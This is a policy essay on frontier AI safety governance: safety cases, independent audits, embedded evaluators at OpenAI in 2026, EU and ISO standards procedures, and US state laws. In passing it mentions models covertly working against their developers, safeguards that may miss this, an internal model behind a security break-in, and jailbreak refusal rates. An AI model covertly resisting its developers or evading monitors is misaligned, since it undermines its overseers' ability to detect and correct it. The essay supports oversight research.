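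They propose to fix this by basing the safety case on a risk assessment that begins before development. For biological weapons, the case would record what the developer did in pre-training and post-training to limit the model's abilities. Managers would also have to consider the dangers of a new design before building it. For example, a design might improve performance but produce a chain of thought that people can't read.

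The 2026 incidents support the criticism. Apollo Research tests models for signs that they covertly resist their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model.

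Existing research does give development some attention. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, says developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counts design, training and fine-tuning as development. Feakins and colleagues accept that Buhl and colleagues discuss the whole lifecycle, but say they do so only briefly. OpenAI's proposal now covers training directly. If it led to a separate safety case for reinforcement learning, Feakins and colleagues would probably still be dissatisfied, because they object to splitting the case by phase.

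Another reply is that frontier developers don't understand their product as well as aircraft engineers understand theirs. An engineer can explain why a stronger blade makes an engine safer, but an AI developer often can't predict how a change in the training data will affect a model's behaviour. Tests will therefore have to provide more of the evidence than they do in aviation. That is a reason to give evidence from development less weight, but it would still be useful. For example, a reviewer who knew that a model had trained in faulty environments would know which behaviour to test for.

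### Confirmation bias

People who set out to argue that a system is safe may look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised this objection to safety cases in 2011. One example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified.

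Feakins and colleagues call a safety case that merely confirms what its writers already believe "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has a related objection to safety cases for frontier AI. He thinks they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case is a way to gather evidence about risks throughout development. This is a fair description of good practice, but the company that wants to launch the model still decides which evidence to gather.

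Other industries reduce the problem by having someone else check the work. IEC 61508 calls for assessors to be more independent at higher integrity levels, up to a separate organisation at SIL 4. British nuclear operators have independent reviewers examine important safety cases, and the regulator can withhold permission. Some engineers also list defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false, and have to answer each one.

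Haddon-Cave suggested replacing safety cases with "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. OpenAI's dissent report serves a similar purpose alongside the safety case. It will work only if employees can write a damaging report without fearing for their jobs.

Three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI doubt that employees still feel this secure. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that their dismissal made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Jasmine Wang had jointly led OpenAI's safety case programme. The three are parties to the dispute, but current employees would take a risk by confirming their account.

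### Independent audits

An outside auditor has less reason to confirm the company's view. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify developers' claims using confidential information, and evaluate their practices against relevant standards. Audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social effects such as addiction. Auditors would examine the whole company, because its models can cause harm even if it never releases them.

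The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can provide.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
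| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less for granted and examine more of the company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Unlike the integrity levels in IEC 61508, assurance levels don't reflect the size of the risk. A company with a dangerous model could pass an AAL-2 audit of its claims if they were accurate and modest.

Depending on the level, auditors might need to interview staff and inspect model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records. Part of the audit team could review the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The auditors would choose their own measures and criteria, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A finding would expire if its assumptions stopped being true, much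 as an EU Model Report needs an update when its justification no longer holds.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors protect their independence by disclosing financial ties and waiting before moving between audit work and the industry. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Companies might still pay their auditors, so the researchers also call for work on other ways to fund audits.

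Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could do such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical difficulties well, but their employers would also benefit from more auditing. They acknowledge that auditing could become box-ticking, and recommend an accreditation scheme and a body that audits the auditors.

### What outside evaluators could see in 2026

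The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how restricted outside access was in the summer. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit organisation first had two days at OpenAI's offices, and later visits brought the total to six. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

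In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations. The terms of these agreements vary considerably, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* collects many of them.

| Evaluator | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
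| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The new agreements provide much more than six days on site. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the team can see relevant code, datasets and training results, including the model's available reasoning and rewards, and can query versions of the model from partway through training. A safety case for a training run would need this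 kind of evidence. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter engagement of six weeks on site.

Access to employees is more restricted. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The emails about monitoring suggest that an evaluator with test results but no access to internal discussions would probably not learn that executives had set aside a warning. OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

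Apollo can publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and explain how redactions weaken its conclusions.

The assessors' access to confidential information goes some way towards AAL-2 by the standard of Brundage and colleagues, but the scope of the assessments does not. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The limit on Transluce also matters because an unreleased research model was behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found that OpenAI's evaluations had missed a similar fault in another internal model, it could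 tell the company but not the public.

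## How standards are written, revised and made binding

Auditors need a benchmark against which to evaluate a developer's practices. Formal standards could provide one, but committees write them slowly, and they aren't binding until a law, regulator or contract requires compliance.

### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. National standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany, send experts to draft the text, then vote on it.

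| Stage | What happens | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote on whether to start | Several members must promise to take part |
| Working draft | Experts write and revise the text | The experts agree that it is ready |
| Committee draft | Members comment and the experts try to settle objections | Consensus; the committee may skip this stage |
| Enquiry | All national members vote and comment | A 12-week ballot, with two-thirds of the committee's voting members in favour and at most a quarter of all votes against |
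| Approval | Members vote yes or no on the final draft | An eight-week ballot with the same majorities |
| Review | Members confirm, revise or withdraw the standard | Within five years of publication at ISO |

Consensus here means that no important group maintains its opposition on a substantial point, so a determined minority can delay a text even if it lacks the votes to defeat it. ISO normally gives a committee 18, 24 or 36 months to publish a standard. Most of that time goes into drafting and answering comments, and the last two ballots together take only 20 weeks.

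Frontier developers work much faster than standards committees. Anthropic released at least four models between the start of September and 9 November 2026, and revised its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 3.0 to 3.4 in under five months. If the length of task that models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold during an 18-month standards project and 512-fold during a 36-month one. The trend may not last that long, but a committee that starts today can't know what models will be able to do when it finishes.

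Reviews don't close the gap. Ziosi and colleagues report that IEC review periods range from three to 12 years, and a review only decides whether to start a revision. The current edition of IEC 61508 is 16 years old.

Committees can publish sooner by choosing a technical specification or a publicly available specification, such as ISO/PAS 8800, which needs less agreement than a full standard. A company writing its own rules is faster still because it needs nobody else's agreement. This independence also let Anthropic narrow its threshold for automated research while approaching it. A committee that included Anthropic's competitors and critics would have taken longer and might have rejected the change.

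### The European standards for the AI Act

The EU relies on standards more directly than most governments do. The Commission asks a European standards organisation to write a standard for a law. The finished standard gains special legal status only if the Commission finds it satisfactory and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity": authorities assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

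The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for the AI Act, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is doing the work. The main dates show how long the procedure has taken.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission sends its request |
| 9 April 2024 | Work starts on the risk management standard, prEN 18228 |
| February 2025 | Commission officials review all the drafts |
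| 30 October 2025 | The quality management standard, EN 18286, goes out for public enquiry |
| May 2026 | The risk management draft goes to national members for enquiry |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 gains legal effect |

According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), EN 18286 is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act and carries a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management. The Commission had waited nearly 41 months for it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented the standard in July, and it became a route to compliance 11 weeks later, on the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

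The February 2025 review explains part of the delay. A dozen officials examined the drafts and found problems with the requirements' level of detail, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. The European Commission describes the review in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The reviewers used a checklist that calls for clear requirements, reproducible tests, and requirements on the product instead of on the company's competence or resources. That last criterion suits standards for physical products better than standards for quality management systems, which largely set requirements on the company.

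CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure to save time. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that their technical board made two decisions in autumn 2025 to support the committee. According to Longterm Wiki, standards due by the end of 2026 could skip the separate final vote if the enquiry vote was positive. EN 18286 took eight and a half months from enquiry to adoption.

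The legislature also postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, which were to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force six days before that date, moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the postponement allows time for the standards and other support. It helps companies that want to comply, but it also gives companies that dislike the duties a reason to prolong the drafting of standards.

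Like the EU Code of Practice, the draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires a provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, according to DIN's summary. It also excludes risks to the organisation itself, which ISO 31000 covers. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet Article 17 of the AI Act on similar grounds, because its concept of risk and overall aim differed from the Act's. A 42001 certificate therefore gives a developer no presumption of conformity.

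None of these standards covers the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission's request concerns Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, which deal with high-risk systems, while the duties on models with systemic risk are in Article 55. If a recruitment company builds its product on a frontier model, EN 18286 can help the company show that it complies, but the standard gives the model's developer no presumption under Article 55. The postponement also leaves the duties on general-purpose models unchanged, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026).

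Until a harmonised standard exists for general-purpose AI models, the EU AI Act lets their developers rely on the Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code in about nine months, with comments from roughly a thousand participants, and national standards bodies did not vote on it. It is the closest the EU has to a frontier AI standard, and it exists partly because the ordinary procedure would have been too slow.

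### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

Harmonised standards raise a question of accountability because private organisations write them, yet they acquire legal effect. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that such standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail. In 2024 the Court found an overriding public interest in access to the finished standards, which standards bodies normally sell.

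Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that studies lobbying, complained that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the experts' affiliations, any consultants' clients, and the minutes of meetings to be public. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) had told the group that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produce "or the way in which they produce it". Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, questioned this position in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, which opened her inquiry that September.

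In its reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process. Seven of its officials observe the committee but don't vote or help with drafting. But the Commission defended keeping drafts, agendas and minutes secret. A draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, so in the Commission's view the right of access to law doesn't cover these documents. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and said it had no record of the experts' affiliations.

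The legal argument is coherent, but it leaves outsiders with the least information while the text can still change. They can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but by then the experts have settled many of the choices, and outsiders can't see who argued for them.

The two sides also disagree about who takes part. A March 2025 questionnaire found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21, which is some evidence against the complaint that industry dominates. However, a head count doesn't measure influence, and without published affiliations outsiders can't check whether an "independent" expert has a technology company as a client. The Commission funds groups representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment so that they can participate, and the small-business group leads the working group on risk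 and quality management. These groups still find the work long and expensive.

By April 2026, Ombudsman Anjinho thought the Commission had clarified its role but left important issues open. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked what legal power it had to demand more openness from the standards bodies. On 27 November, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she pressed it to act, though an ombudsman can't compel it to comply.

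### Testing standards and guidance

The international work closest to frontier development is ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for testing generative AI proposed by Singapore. SC 42 considered the proposal at a meeting of more than 250 experts in Singapore in April 2026. According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), the standard would standardise approaches to benchmarking and red teaming so that results are easier to reproduce and compare.

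A common test method could make developers' safety results easier to compare. Suppose two developers each report that their models refuse 90% of dangerous requests. One allowed its testers a single attempt at each request, while the other allowed ten and counted a refusal only if all ten failed. The second result is much stronger, even though the figures are the same. A common method would have both developers state the number of attempts, the tools the testers had and the model version they tested.

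The standard would do less to determine which dangers to test for or what score is good enough. IDM expects the usual multi-year process. If the standard were published two years after the April meeting, it would appear just after March 2028, when OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher.

NIST can publish guidance faster because it needs no international ballot. In January 2025 it issued a second draft of its guidelines on managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. Later that year it began a "zero drafts" pilot, in which it collects comments on a subject such as model documentation, writes a first text and passes it to a standards committee. This could save the committee some time on its first draft, but not the time it needs to reach agreement.

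The Frontier Model Forum's members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its reports on capability assessments, safeguards and outside testing describe methods that those companies know at first hand. This makes the reports useful, but they lack independence because the companies that would have to follow the advice belong to the body that writes it.

### State laws in the United States

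Legislators can require a developer to write, publish and follow its own rules. This makes the rules binding without legislators having to write them or wait for a committee to do so.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, does this for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must:

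- write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and review it every year
- publish any material change within 30 days, with its reasons
- publish a report with each new frontier model, which summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators
- regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury

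SB 53 requires the framework to cover listed subjects, such as thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights, but the developer decides what to promise on each. The developer must also explain how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Because SB 53 names no particular standard, it doesn't tie developers to an old edition, and a new ISO standard would become relevant without the California legislature amending the law. However, a developer could explain that it had adopted very little of that standard.

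SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, such as not following the developer's own framework.

This gives developers a reason to promise less, because a developer that says only that it "may consider" pausing can hardly violate that commitment. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and wrote the separate compliance framework that Nathan Calvin criticised to meet SB 53. Anthropic can therefore be more ambitious in the voluntary policy, but the state can enforce only the compliance framework.

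New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and like SB 53 it does not require audits. It sets a stricter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can issue rules, so New York can add details without passing another law.

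A developer would have to report an incident in New York within three days of learning of it, but could normally wait two weeks in California. It would probably follow the shorter deadline everywhere. Illinois has its own frontier measure, SB 315, and each additional law makes it more likely that states will define an incident differently. Different definitions are harder to reconcile than different deadlines, because choosing the earliest date doesn't settle what must be reported.

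### A stable core with annexes

A committee could also address the speed problem by dividing the standard in two. The core would contain the parts that seldom change and would go through the full procedure. It might require a test before internal use, name the role that must approve the result, and set how long the developer keeps the records. Technical annexes would name the tests, pass marks and types of attacker, and a smaller group could revise them in weeks. When every strong model scored 100% on ExploitBench, the group would replace that test without changing the core.

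FIPS 140-2, a US federal standard from 2001 for products that encrypt data, is a close precedent for separating a standard's stable core from annexes that can change more often. Its annexes listed the algorithms that a product could use, and NIST updated those lists repeatedly while the core stayed in place until its successor appeared in 2019. The split worked well for updating the standard, but assessment didn't keep up. Laboratories had to test each product and government staff had to check the results, and in recent years manufacturers have often waited more than a year for a certificate. Frontier developers would have the same difficulty if an annex changed in three weeks and auditors needed six months.

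Putting material in an annex doesn't by itself make it quick to revise. ISO/IEC 27001, the main standard for managing information security, has an annex of controls that follows the same revision procedure as the rest of the standard. The 2013 edition listed 114 controls, and the next edition, which listed 93, appeared nine years later.

The main objection is that whoever controls the annexes decides what the standard requires. Suppose the core requires a model to reach "the refusal rate in Annex A" in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. If the annex sets the rate at 90%, GPT-6 Astra passes and GPT-5.6 Sol, at 59%, fails. If the group lowers it to 55%, both pass, even though the core is unchanged.

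This happened with the cryptography annexes, which listed Dual_EC_DRBG as an approved method for generating random numbers. NIST had published the method in 2006 with help from the National Security Agency (NSA). In 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants could have kept a secret that let them predict its output. NIST could have changed the list at any time after that, but it advised against using the method only in September 2013, after press reports based on Edward Snowden's documents indicated that the NSA had planted the weakness.

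The parties to a binding agreement can share control over its revision. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, governments can vote to tighten the limits on listed substances without ratifying a new treaty. The change needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed countries voting, and it also binds the countries that voted against it. Governments have used this power several times. Adding a new substance still requires a formal amendment, so the faster procedure applies only to substances that the parties have already agreed to regulate.

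A frontier standard could borrow that limit. Choosing a test is a technical matter that a small group can settle quickly. Deciding how much risk society should bear is not, so the risk tolerance and any pass mark derived from it belong in the core. The group could also be allowed to make a test harder at once but have to follow the full procedure to make it easier. Even then, someone would have to watch for tests so expensive that only the largest developers could afford to run them. The group would also need to publish its members' affiliations and the reasons for its decisions, which JTC 21 doesn't do now.
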